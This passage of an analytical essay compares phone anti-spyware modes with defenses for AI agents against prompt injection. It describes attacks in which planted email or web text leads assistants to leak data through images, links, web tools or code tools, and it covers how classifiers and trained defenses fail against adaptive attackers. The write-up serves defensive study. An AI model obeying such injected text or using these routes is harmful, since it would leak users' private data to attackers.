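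The Salesforce case shows why removing a risky feature partially is much weaker than removing it completely. In EchoLeak and ReLeak's image attack, the data left through an approved Microsoft service. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, could contact only a short list of sites, but the list included Anthropic's own file service, where an attacker could have an account. The default list for Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included a public site that records whatever anyone sends to it. A company that blocks all outside images in its assistant doesn't need a list of approved image sources, so it can't approve an unsafe one by mistake.

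Google was slower to restrict Antigravity. In November 2025 it listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue it was working to fix, and one researcher said Google had classified a report about leaks through images as intended behavior.

New features can also reopen a way for data to leak. In May 2026 researchers reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. The email could contain images hosted elsewhere, and opening it could send data to an attacker even though the email itself went only to the user. Project Zero's advice to review each new phone feature for what it exposes would have been useful here.

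### Whether users would miss the features

The main objection to removal is that the phone features were unusually easy to give up. Hardly anyone wants to receive a Dolby soundtrack as a text message. People use agents to read mail, browse the web, send messages and run code, and each of those abilities can let an attacker in, do damage or let data out. The web browsing that ShadowLeak exploited, for example, is central to a research agent. Even Willison says he gets enormous value from coding agents that run with as few restrictions as possible, though he worries about the risk.

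Defenders of removal can answer that many features that let data out have little to do with what the user asked for. In September 2025 Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, released AI agents with a web search tool. The tool accepted full web addresses as well as search terms, and a researcher showed that an attacker could use it to extract a company's client data. Willison suggested removing the option to enter addresses, which would have made almost no difference to someone using the agent to research a competitor.

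The same is true of the channels used to send data out in EchoLeak and ReLeak: external images, links followed in the background and a network connection from the code tool. Removing them completely would have stopped all four thefts, and people using Copilot for their mail would have lost very little.

This reply doesn't cover agents that need outgoing connections to do their job. An assistant that answers customers has to send mail, and one that books travel has to contact airlines. Their developers must either accept a less useful product or find another defense. Outgoing routes that a product doesn't need are also hard to find. Willison considers the ways a tool could leak data "almost limitless", and Microsoft's repeated repairs to Copilot support that. A company would do better to block all outgoing traffic except the few connections a task needs than to remove routes one at a time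 as researchers report them.

Better protection against prompt injection could make some removals unnecessary. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most plans of Claude Code, its coding agent. The mode spares users from constantly approving actions. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic to test the mode, made 720 attempts to misdirect the agent, using three Claude models, and all failed. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any such protection would catch a malicious software package that the agent had an ordinary reason to install.

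If results like these hold up against attackers who adapt, companies will have less reason to remove features that people rely on. They would still have good reason to remove a route for sending data out that nobody uses, since users lose almost nothing and the protection works even when an attacker fools the model.

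## The case for an optional hardened mode

Removing a feature for everyone works best when hardly anyone would miss it. But attackers also exploit functions that most people want, such as link previews, video calls and web search. An optional hardened mode is a compromise in which people who have reason to expect an attack, such as reporters and dissidents, give up functions that everyone else keeps. Because only volunteers lose these functions, a company can remove much more than it could for all its customers.

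Apple introduced the best-known hardened mode, Lockdown Mode, in 2022. It mostly limits what strangers can get into a phone. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a setting with the same name in February 2026, but that one mostly limits what can get out of a chat.

### What Apple's Lockdown Mode switches off

At the launch, Apple offered "an extreme, optional level of security" for "very few" users, as Fortune (2022) reported. Apple's *Lockdown Mode support* describes what the mode does now:

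| Area | What the user loses | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Most attachment types, links and link previews | Plain text, and certain images, videos and audio |
| FaceTime | Incoming calls from anyone the user hasn't called in the past 30 days | Calls from people the user has called recently |
| Invitations | Invitations to Apple services, such as managing a home, from people the user has never invited | Invitations from people the user has invited before |
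| Web | Some complex web technologies, and sometimes fonts and images | Other browsing, and full function on sites the user exempts |
| Connections | Links to computers and accessories while the phone is locked, automatic joining of insecure Wi-Fi, 2G | Wired connections once the phone is unlocked |
| Management | New configuration profiles and enrollment in device management | Management that was in place beforehand |

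Ordinary phone calls and emergency features carry on as before.

One web technology named in Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode* is just-in-time compilation of JavaScript. A browser normally translates a page's JavaScript into fast machine code while the page runs. The translator is complicated, and its input comes from whoever wrote the page, so attackers have good reason to look for bugs in it. Pages still run without the translator, but more slowly.

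Several of the limits cover routes that NSO seems to have used. BLASTPASS arrived as a Wallet pass, which isn't an image, a video or audio. Beer suspects that NSO had first learned the phone's memory layout by attacking HomeKit, and Lockdown Mode's block on strangers' home invitations may have closed that route. FORCEDENTRY is harder to judge because it was a PDF with a name ending in .gif, and Lockdown Mode still accepts certain images. A filter that relied on file names would have let it in, but one that checked the contents might not have.

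The mode doesn't replace updates, and Apple advises people to install the latest software before turning it on. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) shows why by describing a campaign that the security company Sekoia uncovered in October 2026. Attackers had compromised or cloned websites in the United States, Ukraine, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria, and a vulnerable phone only had to load one of their pages to be attacked. According to Sekoia, the phones' makers had already fixed every flaw the attackers used.

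### Google's and WhatsApp's versions

Google (2025) announced Advanced Protection for Android 16 in May 2025. Turning it on activates a set of protections that the owner then can't disable individually. Apple, by contrast, lets people exempt particular websites and apps from its browsing limits. Google's rule stops users from gradually undoing their own protection, but someone who needs one blocked function may have to give up the entire mode.

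Most of Google's measures strengthen the phone instead of cutting it off from strangers. ITdaily's *Android 16 gets advanced security mode for high-risk users* lists memory tagging, which helps the processor catch memory corruption, and an automatic shutdown after long inactivity. SecurityWeek also lists theft detection, safe browsing and call screening. Memory tagging could help against a flaw like the one in the Dolby decoder even if the phone kept decoding audio from strangers.

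The drawbacks for users seem milder than those of Apple's mode. *Google’s Advanced Protection Arrives on Android* mentions websites that break because Chrome runs without its JavaScript optimizer, a ban on apps from unknown sources, and call screening that may flag legitimate callers. A more unusual complaint is that the protections vary by phone, so people without a Google Pixel have trouble knowing what the mode protects them from.

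Advanced Protection also includes Intrusion Logging, which keeps a protected record of the phone's system events. If the owner suspects an attack, a security professional can examine the record later. The log may not stop any attack, but it would make a successful one harder to hide. Google's *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android* explains that owners can turn on the logging or skip it when they set up the mode.

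WhatsApp (2026) announced its own version, Strict Account Settings, on January 27, 2026. Meta's *WhatsApp Strict Account Settings* (2026) describes it as a "lockdown-style" feature for the few people, such as journalists and public figures, who may face rare and sophisticated attacks. It blocks attachments and media from people outside the user's contacts, silences calls from strangers, and, according to Republic World (2026), turns off link previews.

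Apple filters attachments mainly by file type, and WhatsApp filters them by sender. WhatsApp's rule keeps out a stranger's file in any format, so nobody has to guess in advance which decoder has a bug. But it doesn't help if the attacker has taken over a friend's account. Apple's rule applies to friends as well, but anyone can still attack the decoders for the permitted formats.

The 2025 attack on WhatsApp users went through the messages that keep linked devices in sync. Strict Account Settings might not have stopped it, because the attacker didn't have to send the victim an attachment in a chat.

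### Four years without a known infection

In March 2026, nearly four years after releasing Lockdown Mode, Apple told TechCrunch that it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device with the mode on (MacRumors, *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked*, 2026). Apple has an obvious interest in saying so, but Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who runs Amnesty International's security lab, had seen no evidence of a successful attack either.

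There is also direct evidence that Lockdown Mode works. Citizen Lab has confirmed that it blocked at least two attacks, one using Pegasus and the other using Predator, spyware from a company that is now part of the Intellexa group. Google's researchers found spyware that abandons an infection when it detects Lockdown Mode, apparently because its operators don't want to leave traces that could expose the attack.

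Amnesty and Citizen Lab have found many infected iPhones, but no case in which spyware bypassed Lockdown Mode. Because they were looking for infections, this absence is some evidence that the mode helps. Its strength depends on what share of the targets had the mode on. Suppose investigators had confirmed 100 infections, and 5% of the people attacked had Lockdown Mode on. If the mode made no difference, the chance that all 100 infected phones would have it off is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so finding none with it on would be strong evidence that the mode helps. If only 1% of the targets had it on, the chance would be about 37%, and the same finding would be very weak evidence.

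Investigators also can't count infections they never find, and many discoveries depend on an attacker's mistakes. Beer, for example, could work out parts of BLASTPASS because failed attempts had left crash logs. An attacker skilled enough to beat Lockdown Mode may also leave fewer traces, which would make successful attacks the hardest to find. A log like Android's would help show whether that is happening.

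Apple alerts people it believes spyware operators have targeted, and Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* advises those who get an alert to switch on Lockdown Mode. That is good advice, but some people therefore start using the mode only after an attack. Ó Cearbhaill's statement covers only phones that had the mode on when they were attacked.

When spyware gives up on a phone in Lockdown Mode, the user benefits, whatever the reason. But this also means that part of the mode's record reflects the caution of attackers, who preferred not to risk an expensive exploit on a phone where it might fail and be noticed. If many more targets used Lockdown Mode, attackers would have a stronger reason to work on beating it.

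Lockdown Mode may also protect a phone that someone has seized. In *FBI Couldn’t Get into WaPo Reporter’s iPhone Thanks to One Security Setting*, Landes reports that in January 2026 FBI specialists failed for more than two weeks to extract data from a Washington Post reporter's phone. Landes credits the mode, which is plausible because it blocks wired connections while the phone is locked. But the case provides no evidence about whether the mode stops attacks through messages.

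### A jailbreak with Lockdown Mode on

On November 3, 2026, the security research team Calif posted a video of an iPhone 18 Pro that they had jailbroken while Lockdown Mode was on. A jailbreak is a hack that removes Apple's restrictions on what a phone can run. MacRumors reported it the same day in *iPhone Jailbreak Gets Past Lockdown Mode and Survives an Update* (2026).

Rechsteiner (2026), in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*, describes the attack in more detail. The victim accepts a malicious PDF over AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files between devices, and shortly afterwards the phone displays an animation that Calif designed. The victim then updates the phone to iOS 27.2, but the animation returns as soon as someone starts to enter the passcode. It is not known whether the attack would work on a phone that already had iOS 27.2.

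The victim had to accept the file, so this was not a zero-click attack, as Adorno (2026) points out in *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*. By default, iPhones accept AirDrop files only from contacts. An owner can open AirDrop to everyone, but the phone switches that off again after ten minutes.

A video alone is weak evidence. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* cites a warning from the website MacTrast that such videos are now easy to fake with AI, and that the jailbreak could have been in place before the recording began. Calif had published no technical details by November 8, and Apple had not publicly responded.

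Within days, Stefan Esser, a German researcher on the team, told the news site Heise that a phone in Lockdown Mode displays PDFs from AirDrop or Safari in Apple's Preview app. In that app, Apple's strongest memory protection, Memory Integrity Enforcement, runs only when Lockdown Mode is on, and Calif found a way around the protection. The jailbreak survived the update because it relied on a bug in a part of the system that the update didn't change. Apple hadn't fixed the bug because Calif hadn't yet sent Apple the details.

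Calif had already shown a series of iPhone attacks on October 16 at Hexacon, a security conference in Paris, and in *iPhone*, Calif (2026) promised to release everything "in due time". According to MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert*, those attacks began with a PDF sent by iMessage or Signal. Esser says the October jailbreak also worked in Lockdown Mode, although the videos didn't show it. It is still unclear how the PDF would reach such a phone, since Lockdown Mode blocks most types of attachment in Messages.

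So the video is probably genuine, and Adorno calls it the first confirmation that Lockdown Mode can be fooled. It shows that skilled attackers can take over a phone in Lockdown Mode once they get a suitable file onto it. This doesn't contradict Apple's statement in March, which was about spyware attacks on real victims.

Esser calls Apple's statement mainly marketing. He says the mode can't really prevent attacks, only switch functions off, tighten protections and turn zero-click exploits into one-click exploits. That description seems fair, but his verdict seems harsh, because requiring a click makes an attack harder. A government that wants to spy on a reporter can send a zero-click exploit and try again if it fails. If the reporter has to accept a file first, the attacker needs a convincing pretext, and the reporter may refuse the file and pass it to Citizen Lab.

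How Calif finds its bugs is more worrying. According to a talk by the team, it has access to an unreleased OpenAI cybersecurity model that can help it build one-click and zero-click attacks within hours. Spyware operators avoided phones in Lockdown Mode partly because a good exploit was expensive and they didn't want to lose it. If exploits become cheap, operators may be less careful.

### What ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode switches off

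OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a mode meant to stop prompt injection from making ChatGPT send private data out of a conversation. OpenAI announced it on February 13 for organizations using ChatGPT in business, education and healthcare, and extended it to personal and small-business accounts from June 4.

The mode is a deterministic control, so no injected text can switch it off. OpenAI disables some features entirely because it can't give a strong guarantee that data would be safe with them on. These are the main changes, from OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, next to earlier attacks on ChatGPT and Copilot that used similar routes:

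| Function | In Lockdown Mode | Earlier attack by a similar route |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored | ShadowLeak |
| Deep Research | Off | ShadowLeak |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not display them and can't fetch them from the web | EchoLeak, and ReLeak's image attack |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No access to the network | ReLeak's code tool |
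| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks itself | Off | |
| Downloading files to analyze | Off, though the user can still upload files | |

ShadowLeak got data out by opening a web address on the attacker's server. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of loading them live, so no request leaves OpenAI's network. The user can still ask about most of the web, although results may be out of date or missing.

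Connected apps work differently on personal accounts and in large organizations. On a personal account, the mode stops ChatGPT from accessing outside services live, or changing anything in them, when doing so would conflict with the mode's protections. It may therefore block both data theft and a user's request to go through this morning's email. ChatGPT's finance and shopping features also stop working.

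OpenAI acknowledges that Lockdown Mode doesn't keep injected text out. ChatGPT still reads stored web pages and uploaded files, which can contain an attacker's instructions. The model may follow them and give a wrong answer. The mode only blocks the final step of an attack, in which the data leaves. OpenAI calls prompt injection "a challenging research problem" and is limiting the damage before it has a solution.

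Lockdown Mode doesn't turn off ChatGPT's memory, which carries information between conversations. The CoSnitch attack on Copilot relied partly on lasting changes to that assistant's memory, so people cautious enough to use the mode might want to turn memory off separately. The mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A developer who turns on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT but gives Codex internet access still has an agent that can send data out.

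Users can also switch the mode off for a single chat, which makes it more bearable. A lawyer can use it for client files and then turn it off to plan a vacation. But people will be most tempted to turn it off when it has just stopped them from doing something, and they may be working with private material at the time.

The announcement also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for certain functions in ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's browser, Atlas. For instance, the screen where developers give Codex internet access now has the label, with an explanation of what could go wrong. The labels inform people but don't restrict anything. OpenAI will remove a label when it decides its safeguards have made the function safe enough for general use.

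### What administrators can switch back on

In a large organization, an administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people to it. Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every connected app, so the administrator also chooses which apps they can use and which actions each app can take. If someone also has another role with more access, the Lockdown Mode limits still apply.

OpenAI gives administrators some guidance on the risks:

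- **High risk:** any use of an app the organization doesn't trust, and changes made through a trusted app when outsiders might be able to see the result.
- **Medium risk:** reading through a trusted app, searching material that is already in an index, and changes that only trusted people can see.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* explains that searching the index doesn't trigger a live request to another company, because the data is already on OpenAI's servers. But the material can still be private, and the model can still pass it on if another route is open.

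If a law firm's administrator lets ChatGPT only read the firm's mail and case files, a stranger's email might distort a summary, but the attacker would have few ways to get information out. If the administrator also lets ChatGPT send email, the attacker again has the main way to get information out, because a misled model could write to anyone. Letting ChatGPT add notes to a case file is less dangerous, as long as only the firm's lawyers can see them.

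Administrators may find it hard to judge who can see the result of an action. In ReLeak's file attack, Copilot only saved a file in the victim organization's own storage, but Microsoft's background processing sent the data out. A careful administrator could easily have classed saving that file as a change only trusted people would see.

OpenAI leaves this choice to administrators because some organizations depend on their apps. The concession is sensible, but as a result, two companies that have both turned on Lockdown Mode may have very different protection. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode stops all data theft, and lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of functions and new techniques as remaining risks.

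### Limiting what gets in and what gets out

Apple and OpenAI made different choices because their products have different weaknesses. On a phone, the danger is in complicated parsers, so Apple blocks the files that need them and allows plain text. An AI agent can be attacked through plain text, so a filter that blocked file types such as PDFs would still let through a sentence in the email that misleads the model.

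A filter by sender, like WhatsApp's, would work better for agents that read mail. Refusing all mail from strangers is too disruptive to impose on everyone, but some people at high risk might accept it.

OpenAI's method would not work well on phones. An attacker who takes control of a phone's core can override the software that enforces any limit on outgoing data. BlastDoor's ban on network access applies the same idea on a small scale, but it lasts only until the attacker escapes the sandbox. An attacker who misleads a model gains much less control, because the software around the model still decides whether a request goes out.

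That advantage depends on the software having no gaps like the one in Copilot's code tool. OpenAI's mode removes more functions than it restricts, which should leave fewer places for such gaps.

| | Apple's Lockdown Mode | OpenAI's Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Fewer of a stranger's files reach the phone's parsers | Fewer routes by which data can leave ChatGPT |
| Attacks that remain | A bug in a permitted format, or a file the user accepts | A misleading answer, or misuse of an app that is still enabled |
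| If the attack gets through | The attacker may control the whole phone | The attacker can influence the answer but has few ways to receive data |

The people who need the two modes also differ. A phone exploit is expensive and each use risks exposing it, so spyware operators choose their victims, and dissidents can often guess that they are targets. An attacker can email a prompt injection to every employee of a company for almost nothing. The risk from prompt injection therefore depends more on what a user's assistant can read and do than on who the user is.

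OpenAI's descriptions of its mode have moved in that direction. In February it offered the mode to a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations. It now recommends the mode to people and organizations that handle sensitive data, which could include any doctor's office or accounting firm.

Many of them have to worry about false summaries as well as data theft. A forged email could make an assistant in Lockdown Mode report that a supplier has changed banks. Even if every restriction worked as OpenAI intended, an accountant who believed the summary would still pay the fraudster.

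## The case for training models to resist hidden instructions

Isolation, removal and hardened modes limit the damage after a stranger's email fools the model, but they do little to protect the accountant who believes a false summary. If hidden instructions caused that summary, a model that ignored them would have written a true one.

AI companies are therefore also trying to make the model itself harder to mislead. If they succeed, they will protect every user, including people who have never heard of prompt injection, without removing any features. Users would also no longer have to watch for attacks themselves, which few can do. Willison, quoted in VentureBeat, doesn't think it is fair to tell people who aren't programmers to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection," as users of Claude Cowork are told to do.

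### Ending memory corruption on phones

Phone makers have a similar goal for parsers. Fixing bugs one at a time leaves others for attackers to find, so phone makers have tried to make memory corruption in general much harder to exploit.

One method is to write new code in languages that prevent most such bugs. Apple introduced Swift in 2014, and Android has used Rust since 2021, according to Consumer Reports' *Apple’s New iPhone Memory Protections Safeguard Devices Against Sophisticated Attacks*. But phones still contain a lot of older code, such as the WebP decoder that BLASTPASS exploited inside BlastDoor, and rewriting it all would take many years.

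For the older code, Apple added a check to the processor, which it described in *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, published in 2025 with the iPhone 17. When a program asks for a block of memory, the phone can attach a secret tag to the block, and the program must present the matching tag whenever it reads or writes there. If a crafted image makes a decoder write past the end of its block, the write reaches a neighboring block with a different tag, so the processor stops it and the system can shut the program down. The phone also changes a block's tag before reusing the memory, so an attacker can't exploit an old reference to it.

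Apple's attack researchers spent five years trying to defeat the design. They tried to adapt exploit chains that attackers had used against real iPhones, and they tested newer bugs that seemed most likely to still work. They couldn't rebuild any of the old chains, even by substituting new bugs.

Outsiders got further the following year, when the Calif team, which later jailbroke an iPhone in Lockdown Mode, built what it called the first public exploit of its kind to work on a Mac despite the protection. The attack started from an ordinary user account on the machine, according to the passages quoted in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit*, so a stranger could not have carried it out just by sending a message. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model helped find the two bugs it used.

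Apple never claimed the protection was perfect. A write that stays within one block can still corrupt the data there, although Apple considers exploitable cases extremely rare. The protection also doesn't address logic flaws like the one that let FORCEDENTRY escape its sandbox. But it covers the phone's kernel and more than 70 other programs, and it works without owners having to turn it on or notice it.

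### Four ways to make a model harder to mislead

AI companies use four main methods, often together.

Training a model on attacks is usually called adversarial training. OpenAI's version uses GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that human testers couldn't find weaknesses fast enough and that the company's newest models had already mastered the common tests. GPT-Red learns through self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing. The attacker plants malicious instructions in material that the defender reads while doing a job. The attacker earns a reward when the attack succeeds, and the defender has to finish the job without obeying the instructions. A model could resist every attack by ignoring every email, so the training has to preserve its ability to do legitimate work.

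OpenAI teaches its models an instruction hierarchy, in which a developer's instructions outrank a user's. Text that arrives through a tool, such as an email or web page, shouldn't make the model do anything the user didn't ask for. If the user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to send a file, the model should write the summary without sending the file.

Models follow the upper part of this ranking better than the lower part. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer, and 97.13% of indirect attacks, in which the instructions come from outside content. One likely reason is that the model can identify which text came from the user, but in an email it must first determine whether a sentence is an instruction to the model, a request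 to a colleague or a quotation.

The software around the model can label an email as untrusted before adding it to the prompt. David C notes that Microsoft found several ways of marking data that made attacks harder, and that even simple tags around the text can help. Labeling takes little work and doesn't require retraining the model. But the label is only part of the text that influences the model's response, and no software forces the model to treat the email as data rather than instructions.

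**Screening with a classifier.** Some classifiers, like the one EchoLeak got past, inspect content before the main model reads it. Others monitor what the agent does afterwards. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. A trained classifier is less literal than a list of phrases, but it still relies on earlier wordings to recognize an attacker's next one.

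Classifiers can add a lot of protection to a trained model. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's May 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without added safeguards and 0.5% with them.

### Attack success rates in 2026

The best public figures come from system cards, the reports AI companies publish on how they tested a new model. The figures below cover attacks delivered through outside content.

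| Model | Test | How many attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average over individual attempts | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average over individual attempts | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average over individual attempts | 3.77% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding, attacker adapts | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
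| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Coding, attacker adapts | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Operating a computer | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Operating a computer | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |

The Astra figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the GPT-5.6 Sol figure comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Digital Applied (2026) took both coding figures from Anthropic's card for Fable 5, and SuperAlign collected the figures for Opus 4.6. The table is slightly out of date because OpenAI and Anthropic both released newer models in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describe those models.

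OpenAI cut its failure rate from 3.77% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% with GPT-6 Astra, about an eighteenfold drop. Anthropic's failure rate on coding fell by about four fifths from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.

However, a company's best score may not apply to the assistant that reads a particular person's mail. GPT-6 Sol came out after Astra, and its failure rate was almost 14 times Astra's. Resistance also varies with the task. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding test, even with 200 attempts, but attacks often succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen. Email assistants read free text from strangers, so a coding score may overstate how well they resist attacks.

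Comparing companies is harder. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported attack rates for several kinds of agent, with and without safeguards, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reported one score for robustness against known attacks. OpenAI has since retired that test because its models had nearly perfect scores. The replacement, which uses GPT-Red, is more demanding, but OpenAI also trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach, so part of Astra's high score may reflect training against a familiar kind of attacker. For its separate tests of jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its rules, OpenAI wrote half the prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training.

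An outside test reduces this problem. Both companies use one run by Gray Swan, which makes automated attack tools. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result then seen on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, published in September, calls the new model the company's most robust yet on that test.

TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages measure how often attacks succeeded in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product. The real risk could be lower, because most criminals are less capable than GPT-Red and other defenses may stop an attack later. It could be higher if attackers find a method that the tests don't cover.

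### How a small failure rate adds up

Suppose each hostile email has the same chance *p* of misleading the model, and one email's result has no bearing on another's. The chance that all *n* hostile emails fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

With the rates from OpenAI's tests, that gives:

| Failure rate per hostile email | 10 emails | 100 emails | 1,000 emails |
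|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol) | 25% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 32% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

An attacker would need to send about 330 hostile emails for an even chance of at least one success against Astra, but only 24 against GPT-6 Sol. Hostile emails are a tiny part of most people's mail, but an attacker can send 330 for almost nothing, and one success may be enough to steal a company's files.

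Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 cast doubt on the assumption that attempts are independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost always succeed. Attackers given 200 attempts succeeded in only 78.6% of scenarios, the rate expected from about eight independent attempts. They evidently succeeded quickly in some scenarios but failed all 200 times in about a fifth of them. The formula therefore exaggerates the risk from a persistent attacker facing one well-protected task.

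The lack of independence can also help the attacker. Suppose someone sends one hostile email to each of a company's 10,000 employees, who all use an assistant with a 0.21% failure rate. The attacker will succeed 21 times on average, whether or not the results are independent. If they are independent, the number will nearly always be close to 21. But if the employees all receive the same email and the assistant always reacts to it in the same way, the attack will usually fail against everyone and occasionally succeed against all 10,000.

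An attacker can improve those odds by first testing emails on a private account with the same product. If roughly one in 480 drafts works on almost everyone, the attacker only has to find that draft and send it. The average success rate across all drafts therefore understates the risk from an attacker who tests first.

### When attackers adapt to the defense

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest used to study persistent attackers. Contestants wrote emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message that its user hadn't asked for. They could see how an attempt had gone and try again. The organizers varied the language model, the way the assistant retrieved mail and the defenses, which included marking untrusted text and screening it with classifiers.

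The contest attracted 839 participants, who submitted 208,095 different attacks. Most of the attacks failed, but some succeeded. The average participant submitted about 248, which suggests that the 200 attempts in Anthropic's tests are a realistic allowance for one motivated person. That may be too few for an organized group or for an AI agent that can write attacks continuously. The language models in the contest were small and are now old, so its success rates are weak evidence about Astra or Fable.

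Later in 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published a more damaging test in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They argued that developers usually test a defense against a fixed set of old attacks, while a real attacker studies the defense and designs an attack for it. They attacked 12 published defenses, including special training, careful prompting and filters, with methods adapted to each one. Some of the attacks were automated, and others came from a contest with more than 500 human participants.

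Most of the defenses were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and the human contestants defeated every defense. The paper's 14 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the companies that train models to resist attacks know how badly such defenses can fail.

The paper gives good reason to distrust any success rate from a test in which the attacker couldn't adapt to the defense. It doesn't show that training is useless, because many of the 12 defenses were academic projects applied to much weaker models than those of late 2026.

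OpenAI's use of GPT-Red partly answers that criticism, because its attacker also learns from the models it faces. The evidence since then is mixed. Claude Code's auto mode withstood every attempt by Trajectory Labs. But the PIGuard filter that Ma and colleagues tested became much less reliable once an automated attacker could revise its text, and Microsoft's filter missed all three ReLeak attacks.

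A stronger model doesn't always help either. The security company PromptArmor found a way to make Claude Cowork send out private files, and VentureBeat reports that the attack worked on both Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time.

### The missing line between instructions and data

The sharpest criticism of training came from David C in December 2025. It begins with SQL injection, an attack on websites that programmers have known about since the 1990s. For example, a site might ask for a visitor's name and look it up in a database. If the site's software pastes the name directly into a database command, a visitor can type text that the database treats as part of the command. Programmers prevent this with a parameterized query, which fixes the command in advance and sends the name separately, so the database only looks up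 whatever the visitor types.

This solution works because databases already handle commands and data differently, so programmers could enforce that distinction. A language model has no such distinction, and David C describes training the model and marking or screening its text as attempts to "overlay" one. These methods can reduce the number of successful attacks, but David C warns buyers to distrust any product that is supposed to stop them all.

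David C also cites memory tagging as an example of proper separation, but writes that it marks memory by purpose, which isn't quite how Apple describes it. The processor uses secret tags to check whether a program may use a particular block of memory, regardless of whether the block contains instructions or data. The example still supports the argument, because the check has a definite result that doesn't depend on how cleverly someone wrote the file.

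But the comparison also shows that an imperfect defense can be valuable. A tag in Arm's design, on which Apple's is based, has only 16 possible values, so a blind guess succeeds about 6% of the time, which is worse than any of the OpenAI failure rates above. Tagging still works well, partly because a wrong guess usually crashes the program and leaves a record. But a failed prompt injection usually looks like an email that the assistant handled correctly. David C recommends recording the tools an agent tries to use, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may give a warning.

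David C would prefer to treat the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program tricked into using its special access for someone who lacks it. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and wants designers to plan for that. David C takes a simple rule from a conversation between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email couldn't use any tool that the stranger couldn't use. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that it may be a poor use for a language model.

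OpenAI agrees with part of this. Later in December 2025, it wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams and social engineering. Judging by its work on GPT-Red, OpenAI would probably answer the rest by saying that it wants defenses that improve along with the models, and that the drop from 3.77% to 0.21% took only a few months. A well-trained bank clerk turns away most fraudsters, even though people also have no built-in barrier between instructions and data.

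That is a reasonable case for training, but a bank doesn't rely only on a clerk's training to prevent fraud. It also limits how much one clerk can transfer, and it can change those limits without knowing what the next fraudster will say. OpenAI seems to accept the need for both, since it offers Lockdown Mode for sensitive work while it continues to train its models. The disagreement with David C is mostly about how much an agent should be allowed to do because of its training. On current evidence, David C is right to put fixed limits first wherever one mistake could do serious damage. A failure rate of 0.21% is acceptable for an assistant that sorts newsletters, but not for one that can pay invoices without review.

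Training also lacks the clear goal that engineers have when they fix a parser. A decoder should never write outside its memory, whoever sent the file. Whether an assistant should act on a sentence in an email depends on the sender and on what the user wants. A request for the March sales figures may be routine from the finance director but an attempted theft from a stranger imitating the director. When a user asks an assistant to deal with everything in the inbox, the assistant has to obey some of those emails. CaMeL's source labels avoid part of this difficulty.

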